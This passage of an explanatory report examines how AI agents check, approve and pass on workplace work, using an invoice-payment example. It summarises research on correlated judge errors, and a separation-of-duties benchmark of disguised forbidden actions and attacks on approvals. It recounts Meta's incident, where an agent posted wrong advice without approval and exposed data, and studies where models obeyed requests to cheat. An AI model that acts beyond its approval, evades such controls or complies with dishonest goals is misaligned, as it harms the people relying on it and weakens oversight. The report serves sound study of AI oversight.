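where *ρ* is the correlation. For nine judges the result is 2.18, and at the same correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

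Some of these shared errors come from conventions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics questions. On one chemistry question, all four gave the energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Invoice agents could similarly agree on an amount in the wrong currency, and a vote among them would not expose the error.

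### Whether a different model makes a better checker

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate at which both do so is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The share of errors that two checkers both miss is the share they would miss by chance if they were independent, plus the extra misses that come from making similar mistakes. In tests on 15 openly available models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26 for one method of reading the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4%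 to 8.9%.

Applying those correlations to the 200 faulty invoices shows why the benefit is small. Assume that two agents check every invoice and that an error gets through only if both accept it:

| Each checker misses | Correlation | Errors that get through, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (independent) | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.36 (same family) | 8.5 |
| 10% | 0.26 (different families) | 6.7 |
| 5% | 0.36 (same family) | 3.9 |

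In this example, making both checkers more accurate reduces errors more than choosing them from different model families. A company that replaces a good checker with a weaker one from another developer may end up with more errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't require the company to know the correct answers. The company gives each checker a statement and its opposite separately, such as "the invoice exceeds the order" and "the invoice does not exceed the order". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. The test cannot detect checkers that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so passing it is only weak evidence that the checkers don't share errors.

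Some evidence favours mixing models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as judges of other agents' work. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, which means that each model caught many errors that another missed. Low overlap does not prove that the models err independently, since judges that rarely err would overlap little by chance.

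Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this more directly with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. Restarting the original model without its earlier conversation also made no significant difference, which suggests that separate memories are not enough. Song could not verify some of the records of the same-model reviews, so these comparisons need repeating.

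Agent checkers do much worse on finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. When the researchers paired right and wrong versions by the same author, the models judged both correctly in only 4–19% of pairs.

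Checking an invoice is easier than checking code when the checker can compare the invoice with an order. If the rates for code also applied to invoices, a lenient checker would pass at least 154 of the 200 faulty invoices, and a strict one would hold up more than 4,000 of the 9,800 correct ones. The 60% miss rate in the example is therefore not an extreme assumption.

### Jing's experiment with four separate roles

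In September 2026, Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested whether separate roles outside the model could restrain an agent that was trying to do harm. The system has four:

1. A planner drafts an action, such as changing a file.
2. A policy gate compares it with 17 fixed rules and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers, the gate refuses.
3. An executor confirms that the approval is genuine and unused, and then carries out the action.
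4. An auditor reviews the records on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is ordinary software, so its decision on an action does not depend on which model proposed it. Each approval works once and covers the exact contents of the file that will run, so an agent that changes an approved file needs a new approval. The agent can't edit the gate, its rules or the records.

The benchmark has 313 cases. There are 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attacks on approvals already given, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight versions of the system, from no control at all to the full design inside a sandbox, which restricts what programs can reach on the computer. The main results were:

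| Arrangement | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% | 100% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
| The full four-role system | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, with a last check that the file is unchanged | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The attack figures exclude five disguised commands that could not have run. The last check on the file is meant to catch changes made after approval, so it made no difference to disguised commands. It raised the share of these changes blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

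Jing tested three models as baselines on a subset of 150 cases, running each case five times, and instructed them to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. By majority vote over the five runs, disguised attacks succeeded in 89.8% of cases with Claude Opus 5, 94.9% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29 of 30 normal tasks, and the other two models carried out all 30. The models gave the same verdict in all five runs on only 49–71% of cases.

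These baseline figures make the models' conduct look worse than it was, because Jing counts a request for approval as if the agent had granted it to itself. That assumption is sensible when nobody is watching, but not when a manager answers each request. GPT-6 Astra's 100% therefore includes cases where it asked first. The four-role system was scored the same way, and it still let through 23.0% of the openly dangerous operations inside the sandbox.

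The sandbox also caused the lost utility. It blocked 6 of the 54 normal tasks because it permitted fewer folders than the gate, while the gate blocked none. A company could recover some of that utility by matching the two sets of limits.

Jing calculated the 7.7% partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those, or 7.6%, had an effect. The totals are close, but none of the five attacks that succeeded were among the five the model had predicted, so a company can learn little from the agreement about which attacks to expect. In a paired test, turning off the sandbox let 45 of 88 attacks run that it had stopped.

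Running the system exposed four defects that nobody had found by reviewing the design. An early version approved a file's description rather than its contents, and in two of seven trials a file changed after approval deleted a decoy. Another version accepted the same approval twice. The record-keeping lost up to 31% of entries when eight programs wrote at once, until Jing fixed it.

The experiment gives good evidence for fixed rules and a sandbox, but only on one kind of computer. Because no agent in it approves another's work, it gives no evidence for using agents as approvers. Jing quotes an industry analysis's claim that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other, but does not test collusion between agents.

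### Who may approve in L3M and ContextNest

Other designs forbid self-approval in different places. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon for running teams of agents. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a store for the documents that agents rely on, such as a company's payment policy.

| | L3M | ContextNest |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | New authority, build instructions and risky actions | A new version of a document |
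| Who may not approve | An agent may not grant authority to itself or approve build instructions | The author may not approve that version |
| Who may approve | A parent agent or a person for authority, a person for build instructions, and a reviewer model for risky actions | Another reviewer responsible for that document |
| Main weakness | The reviewer may be the same model as the agent | The rule is off by default |

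L3M's ban on granting oneself authority is a fixed conflict, and a machine-checked proof covers it for all the records that agents can write. L3M's rule for build instructions resembles Jing's approvals, because a person approves the exact text and any edit cancels the approval. An invoice system could likewise send an invoice back to the manager if anyone changes the bank account after approval.

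L3M sends risky actions to a reviewer model that has no tools. If the reviewer rates an action safe and the agent still proposes it, the action runs without a person seeing it. If the two still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides. When nobody is present, the system rejects the action unless the owner has set it to approve such cases. Because the reviewer has no tools, an attacker who takes control of it can't use it to carry out the action. But the reviewer can be the same model as the agent, so both may make the same mistake, and if they agree, no person checks the action. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an extra defence and limited permissions as the real boundary.

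ContextNest lets a reviewer approve a colleague's document but not their own. The system enforces this rule where the document's status changes, so a modified app cannot bypass it. But the rule applies only in "governed" mode. By default, the system approves new documents automatically and agents can use them immediately. Even in governed mode, the system checks only that the identities differ, so an owner with two accounts, or two agents controlled by the same person, could satisfy the rule without any independent judgement.

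### Claudius and its AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment with Andon Labs, in which Anthropic put one AI agent in charge of another at a shop in its offices. An agent called Claudius set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers. It had lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into discounts, so Anthropic added a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on financial requests.

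Under Seymour Cash's supervision, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also allowed refunds to triple and store credits to double, although both cost the shop the full price of an item.

The two agents also missed the same problem when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic writes that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

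The business became profitable, but Anthropic suggests this may have happened despite the manager. Anthropic had also introduced newer models and better tools, so nobody can isolate the manager's effect. It credits much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with research tools before making an offer. A separate agent for custom merchandise also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly different. Claudius still had no access to a payment system and had to go through a person before buying anything.

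This was one experiment, with friendly customers who enjoyed causing trouble, so we can't infer a general failure rate from it. But it shows that a supervisor can regularly refuse requests and look strict in a report of refusals while approving most of what it should question.

### COSO's guidance

COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the 2013 version of that framework to generative AI, including agents. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, which dates the release to 23 February 2026, advises companies to treat the publication as an extension of the framework and not as a rulebook.

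Under the guidance, people who can configure an AI system should not also approve or review its outputs. This resembles Clark and Wilson's rule for people who certify programs, and it covers the administrator whose instructions can influence every invoice. Prompts, thresholds and data connections count as controlled settings, so each change to them should be recorded and approved.

COSO also warns that an agent that routes work may create conflicts of duty. For example, it might send a repair invoice for approval to the employee who ordered the repairs. Companies should simulate new routing rules before using them, require several people to approve changes, and count the conflicts that occur.

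In an example similar to the invoice process, an agent compares records and posts a match to the accounts automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. A person reviews everything else. Changing the threshold requires several approvals and then a check on a sample of the results, because lowering it removes human review from many transactions at once without changing anyone's permissions.

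How much a person should check depends on the risk. COSO distinguishes a manager who approves a match using only the AI's output from one who repeats the match for all items or a sample. In the first case, the company is relying on the AI as evidence that its control works, so it needs records of the prompt, configuration and model version, and a clear reason for its choice of sample. By this standard, a manager who reads only the invoice agent's summary is relying on the agent, even if the written procedure requires human approval.

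COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, or comparing a model's output with that of a fixed algorithm. The evidence on shared errors suggests that two models may not be independent, so a company that uses two should measure how often both accept the same wrong invoice before it counts them as two controls. COSO's guidance sets out what good control should include, but it doesn't report tests of how many errors its recommendations prevent.

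### Who should decide last

Agents have a great advantage as checkers because they can look at everything. An auditor who examines 500 of the 10,000 invoices at random would, on average, see 10 of the 200 errors. The checker in the example misses 60% of errors but still finds 80 because it checks every invoice. It can also check invoices before they are paid, while the auditor may arrive months later. Models in Jing's baseline test cost $0.22 per decision on average, so checking all the invoices at that price would cost about $2,200.

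This is a strong argument for letting agents look for errors, but a weaker one for letting them give the final approval. An agent that can only hold payments adds a chance to catch mistakes, and as long as the other checks stay in place, it can't cause a bad payment that they would have stopped. It will make some honest suppliers wait, though, and if it raised false alarms as often as the strict code reviewers did, the delays would be intolerable. An agent that can release payments can take the place of a better check. The same happens informally when a manager stops reading invoices because an agent has already passed them.

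A fixed rule is the better last step for any check that a company can state exactly. Software can compare the bank account on an invoice with the one on file, confirm that nobody has paid the invoice before and refuse an approval from whoever prepared the payment. It gives the same answer every time, and a persuasive email cannot change that answer. But a fixed rule will also allow payment for repairs that never happened if the order, invoice and approval all match.

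A second agent that reads the same documents has the same problem, even if it runs on a very different model. Clark and Wilson's purchase example works because the person who records the delivery has seen the goods. A checker needs evidence from a source other than the preparing agent, such as a confirmation from someone who has visited the repaired offices. An agent can collect and compare such confirmations, but a person has to inspect the repairs.

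People are slow, and they approve too readily when requests pile up. Someone asked to approve all 10,000 invoices would probably approve them all with little checking. A more realistic arrangement lets an agent check every invoice and hold the suspicious ones, while a fixed rule releases small payments to known suppliers. A person who did not prepare the invoice decides on large payments, new bank accounts and anything the agent has held, with access to the original documents. The company should also give that person a random sample of the invoices the agent passed, because only those can show what it misses.

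## Trust between colleagues when an agent stands between them

A manager who has the original invoice and order can check the price, but not whether the repair firm finished the work. For that, the manager relies on a colleague, such as the head of facilities, who writes that the repairs are complete. An agent may now write that message, shorten it or pass it on. This changes how much the manager can learn from the message and can also change what the manager thinks of the colleague.

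### What readers learn from a colleague's message

The head of facilities vouches for the message, and will look foolish or worse if the ceiling still leaks. The effort behind it is informative too. A two-page report with photographs takes an afternoon, and few people spend an afternoon describing repairs they haven't inspected. The manager also knows whom to ask, so a phone call can settle whether the firm fixed the third-floor windows. An agent can weaken all of this, in ways that depend on what it does with the message:

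| What the agent does | Who vouches | Effort | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the message | The head of facilities, but only if they read it before it went out | Two pages may have taken a minute | The head of facilities, who may know no more than the report contains |
| Summarises it | The head of facilities for the original, and perhaps nobody for the summary | The manager no longer sees the detail and photographs | The head of facilities, who may never have seen the summary |
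| Forwards it | The head of facilities, who may have written it for another reader and purpose | The effort was real but may have gone into a different question | The head of facilities, if the agent kept the name |

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, explain that effort is a credible signal because it takes time and energy and other people can observe it. An agent removes much of that work. It can turn the repair firm's email into a two-page report in a minute, while the manager still needs ten minutes to read it. Effort was always an imperfect guide, since people also work hard on bad reports. An agent may also describe a real inspection more clearly than the head of facilities would. Losing this signal matters most when the reader can't easily check the content.

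### Meta's forum incident

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse it. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could reach sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

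The accounts differ on small points. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the incident to 18 March, which is probably a few days too late, because press reports that week said it happened the week before.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". It also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a spokesperson who said the employee knew they were dealing with a bot, because a disclaimer in the footer identified it as one and the employee's own reply showed it. The spokesperson added that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided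 the trouble with better knowledge or other checks. This defence treats the agent like a colleague who gave bad advice, as anyone might.

The defence is partly right. Engineers gave each other wrong answers long before agents existed, and a company shouldn't let one forum post lead to the exposure of sensitive data, whoever wrote it. A separate check on the change would have worked equally well against a human's mistake.

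A colleague who answers on a forum has decided that the answer is good enough to post, but nobody made that decision here. Given the chance, the engineer who consulted the agent might have spotted the error or kept the answer as a private note. Readers could tell from the disclaimer that a machine had written the answer, but not that the engineer had never approved it.

The number of answers also matters. Suppose engineers' answers are wrong 4% of the time and an agent's 2%, but the agent answers ten times as many questions. The forum then gets five times as many wrong answers from the agent as from the engineers, along with many more right ones. Meta's statement gives neither the error rate nor the number of answers, and a fair comparison between the agent and a person would need both.

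Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only "a human to trust its output". On a trust map, that trust is a "relies on" link. A review of the agent's permissions would have missed it, because the access came from the employee who followed the agent's advice.

### Poor work passed between colleagues

Bad agent-written work wastes colleagues' time more often than it exposes data. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", their term for AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task (Fortune, 2025). In the previous month, 40% had received some, and each case took about two hours to deal with. The Decoder reports that 42% of recipients trusted the sender less,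 and about half thought the sender less creative, capable or reliable.

These results are weaker evidence about AI than they look. The survey asked about work that the recipients already considered bad, so it is unsurprising that they thought less of the sender. The recipients also often had to guess that AI was involved. The survey can't show how people judge a colleague who uses an agent well.

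AB magazine reports that each case took only about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. So by the workers' own estimates, roughly 100 of the 120 minutes would have been lost anyway, which supports Meta's point that people also produce bad work.

The comparison also changes the survey's best-known figure, a cost of $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. BetterUp gives a monthly cost of $186 per employee, but the total works only if that applies to the 40% who received workslop:

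$186 × 12 × 10,000 × 0.40 ≈ $8.9 million

Counting only the extra 20 minutes, the cost attributable to AI is about a sixth of that, or $1.5 million. This assumes that colleagues would have sent as many bad documents without AI. They may well have sent fewer, since each would have taken longer to write, but the survey did not measure that.

### What disclosure does to trust in the sender

The obvious remedy is for senders to say when they have used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, tested how people react in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an article from the university, gives three of the results:

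| Who disclosed AI use | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Trust in the sender fell even when the sender explained that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed it. It also fell among people who often used AI themselves. It fell furthest when somebody else revealed that the sender had used AI.

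Schilke and Reimann (2026) propose that people trust a sender who uses AI less because the use first strikes them as unusual, which makes them doubt the sender's commitment and authenticity. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had started to screen job applicants with ChatGPT. The 76 who had concerns then explained them, and some complained that she was "taking the easy route". Their answers fitted the proposed categories, but the questions encouraged this. One question defined moral legitimacy partly as being "sincere", which is close to asking about authenticity. An experiment and a supplementary replication supported the proposed sequence more directly, though the same team ran both.

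Schilke and Reimann left competence out of the sequence because disclosure could make a colleague seem either more or less competent. A reader may think that AI has made the colleague more capable, or that the colleague can no longer do the job alone.

Independent evidence from 2026 is mixed. Zhang, Geng and Qi (2026), in *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, asked 406 students at two Chinese colleges to think of a classmate who had used AI. The more the classmate used it, the less the student trusted them, but the correlation was only −0.19, so AI use accounted for less than 4% of the variation in trust. After the researchers adjusted for how warm and competent the classmate seemed, the remaining link was significant only for classmates who seemed to understand AI poorly. The survey can't show that AI use caused the lower trust. Students may, for example, notice AI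 use more readily in classmates they already distrust.

Other experiments found no general penalty. In *Man vs. machine*, which tested research blog posts in eleven countries, readers did not distrust text they knew was AI-generated. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied the detail of AI labels on news articles and found that only some labels reduced trust. These results are compatible with Schilke and Reimann's because they mainly concern trust in a text, while Schilke and Reimann studied trust in a person. The manager may believe a report on the repairs and still trust the colleague less for not having written it.

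AI can also help a sender win trust. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* used a game in which one player writes a message to persuade another to send money. The money triples on the way, and the writer decides how much to return. AI made these messages more efficient at building trust. If that also holds at work, a reassuring tone is poor evidence that the writer is trustworthy.

### Why people hide their use of AI

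Many workers avoid the penalty by keeping quiet. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. Half used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues, so their colleagues had fewer chances to notice problems.

Silence can be the better choice for the sender even though exposure is worse than disclosure. Let *d* be the trust that a sender loses by disclosing, *c* the trust lost if someone exposes them, and *p* the chance of exposure. A sender who cares only about being trusted gains from silence whenever

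*p* × *c* < *d*

Suppose that disclosing an agent's work reduces a colleague's trust by 18% and being exposed reduces it by 30%. The 30% is invented, because Ober gives no figure for exposure. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. Silence harms the reader, because the manager who doesn't know that an agent wrote the report may treat its length and detail as evidence of an inspection that never happened.

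### Dishonesty when people delegate

A reader who doesn't know about the agent also doesn't know what the sender asked it to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In their first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reports to a simple program, using one of three methods:

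| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages among those who did. The 15% figure is strict because anyone who moved the dial even one notch from accuracy counted as at least partly dishonest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues used the reported numbers instead. Their explanation is that a goal lets people profit from a lie without putting it into words. At work, someone might tell an agent to "make the repair budget look healthy" without asking for a false figure.

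When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. In a second task, which involved reporting earnings subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare slightly less of the earnings than people (82.9% versus 85.0%).

Human and AI agents differed more in how often they obeyed. When the instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. About half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although they would have earned more by complying. In the tax task, the models complied about 60% of the time. An explicit ban at the end of the user's message was the most effective safeguard, but a company would need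 to write a separate ban for each kind of task.

These models are old, and the cheating tests described earlier show that current ones differ widely, so the compliance rates may not apply to an agent bought today. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents for the die rolls, and the participants were strangers with no reputation to protect. The effect of vague goals depends less on the model, because it concerns what people are willing to ask for. If the head of facilities told a human assistant to report unfinished repairs as complete, the assistant might refuse or mention it to someone. A company that replaces the assistant with an agent may lose that protection even if its procedures stay the same.

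### Labels, named sponsors and a duty to defend the work

A label is the easiest response, and it at least lets the reader know that an agent was involved. But it can achieve little, as Meta's disclaimer shows. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which people without programming skills often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses, even after an explicit warning that AI makes mistakes.

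A more useful label would describe the work: "An agent drafted this from the repair firm's email. I inspected the first two floors but not the third." The manager would then know what to check. About two-thirds of the participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred detailed labels, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option to see more. Detail mainly helps the reader, though, since Schilke and Reimann found that gentler explanations did not prevent a loss of trust in the sender.

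If labels are voluntary, only honest senders lose trust. A compulsory label spreads the loss more fairly if people comply. It might also reduce the loss by making AI use seem normal, as Schilke and Reimann recommend. Their theory supports this, because it holds that the loss of trust begins with AI use seeming unusual, but the distrust they found among frequent users counts against it. The University of Arizona's article on the research leaves open whether the loss of trust will fade. Readers may also stop noticing a label that appears on every document.

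When an agent has a named human sponsor, as BNY's digital employees do in their managers, readers know whom to ask about its messages. But they may also see the sponsor's name under a message and wrongly assume that the sponsor checked it. If Meta had named the engineer who consulted its agent as the agent's sponsor, the answer would have been just as wrong and perhaps more convincing. Sponsors therefore need to vouch for each important message as well as for the agent.

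The third option is a rule that whoever sends a document must be able to defend its content without going back to the agent. The manager might ask, "How do you know that the third-floor windows are finished?" A head of facilities who inspected them can answer, even if an agent wrote the report. Someone who told an agent to make the budget look healthy would have to justify each figure.

This rule largely avoids the dilemma over disclosure because it applies equally to work done with and without AI. A sender can comply without admitting to anything, and the reader can judge the answer instead of guessing how much effort went into the work. But the rule takes time and works only if readers ask. A confident speaker can also defend bad work. The rule also doesn't cover a summary that the manager's own agent makes, because the head of facilities can't defend a text they have never seen. The case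 for this rule rests on reasoning, since none of these studies tested it.

It is still the best default of the three for work that colleagues will act on, with a detailed label where the reader needs to know what the sender checked. Under this default, the agent's answer on Meta's forum would have stayed a draft until the engineer had read it and was ready to defend it under their own name. The engineer would then have decided whether to post it, but this would have prevented the incident only if they had examined the advice closely enough to find the mistake.

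## When human approval is real control

An approval record looks the same whether a manager studied the order for ten minutes or clicked out of habit, so a company needs another way to find out whether its approvals control anything.

### Tracking and tracing

Governments faced this problem with weapons that select their own targets. Many agreed that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one, also meant for civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

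They argue that a person's presence in the process is not enough to give them control. The person may influence only an unimportant part of it, lack information or options, or not understand what the system can do. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on helps cause the outcome but does not control it.

Their theory sets two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if these had been different. Their example is software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. Its answers were mostly right, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

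An invoice process can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent recommends paying repair invoices because they come from a known supplier and look like last month's, and the manager approves them for the same reasons. As long as the supplier is honest, every payment is correct. The company can test for tracking by asking whether it would still have paid if the supplier had never done the repairs. If so, the process does not track the company's reason for paying.

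The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person need not have been able to prevent the outcome at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect pilots to check beforehand that an aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. If an engineer or inspector neglected a duty that the pilot relied on, that person may be responsible instead. By this reasoning, a manager who accepts more approvals than they can check, without protest, shares responsibility for a false payment. If the manager warned the finance director, who changed nothing, the finance director bears more of the responsibility.

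Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that applying the two conditions requires somebody to set a threshold for how reliably a system has to respond to the facts, and that people may disagree about whose reasons count. A system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose.

### Five tests of a reviewer

A company can turn these conditions into practical tests of whoever approves an agent's work:

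| Requirement | How approval fails without it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The manager sees only the agent's summary | Submit an invoice that differs from its summary |
| Skill | The manager sees the original but wouldn't recognise an inflated price | Give the manager invoices with known errors and plenty of time |
| Time | The manager could find the error but has to move on | Divide the working day by the number of requests |
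| Power to refuse | A director overrules the manager, or the agent finds another route | Look up past refusals and what happened next |
| Incentive | The manager's targets reward speed, and nobody thanks them for a refusal | Compare what happens to managers who refuse often and to those who never do |

Failing any one of these tests can make approval a formality. A manager who lacks either the skill or the time to check a purchase can miss an inflated price. The power to refuse is easy to overlook because managers have it on paper in almost every company, but only the record of past refusals shows whether they can use it.

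### Automation bias and lost practice

A reviewer who passes all five tests may still get worse at reviewing. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. According to the summary of earlier research in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), trust, workload and the system's reliability all affect how much people defer, and reliable automation can lead them to monitor it less. Reviewers may therefore supervise an agent less well as it improves. If an agent makes 600 requests a day and 2% are wrong, the reviewer has a chance to see 12 errors a day. If only one in 5,000 is wrong, more than a week may pass without an error, and the reviewer has little reason to expect one.

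Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation": when a machine takes over routine work, the people who now supervise it lose the practice that would help them step in when it fails. A clerk who has entered invoices for ten years may know something that a successor who has only watched the agent enter them doesn't, such as that a certain repair firm never charges for travel. One regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". A company should therefore repeat the skill test from time to time, even for experienced reviewers.

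In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, and agencies and vendors can shift the blame for an algorithm's mistakes to front-line staff. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

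Green's evidence predates today's agents, but the burden of proof he proposes also suits companies. Legal duties of oversight, covered in the next section, give them a reason to appoint a reviewer even if the reviewer can't find errors. A company that expects a manager to approve 600 payments a day should have to show that the manager can catch false ones.

### What people catch when they supervise agents

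Experiments from 2026 suggest that many companies would struggle to show this. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it failed the available checks, and a comment explained why. In the rest the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

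They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, and the rate varied with their skill and with what had just happened:

| Group or situation | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|
| All participants | 39% |
| Beginners in the programming language | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% |
| Directly after a task with a visible failure | 50% |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 9% |

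Participants rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed, so a company can't rely on reviewers to ask for help when they need it. Programming skill made a measurable difference, but experience with AI agents did not. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but the effect may disappear after a single correct result. The 9% comes from only 11 tasks by six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

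Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught it (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures reviewers' diligence by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore favour those who miss defects.

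Better displays of an agent's work may help people catch its mistakes, but they can also reassure people too much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge a web-browsing agent's finished answers. The participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between displays and each participant saw only two wrong answers per display.

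When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In an earlier test, people asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money, and ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none found the correct answer. In a final study, an improved interface helped people find errors faster, but it didn't make their judgements meaningfully more accurate, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. An invoice agent's summary should therefore at least list what the agent assumed and what it couldn't find, but the company would still need to test whether this helps managers catch more errors.

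The largest experiment found the lowest refusal rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

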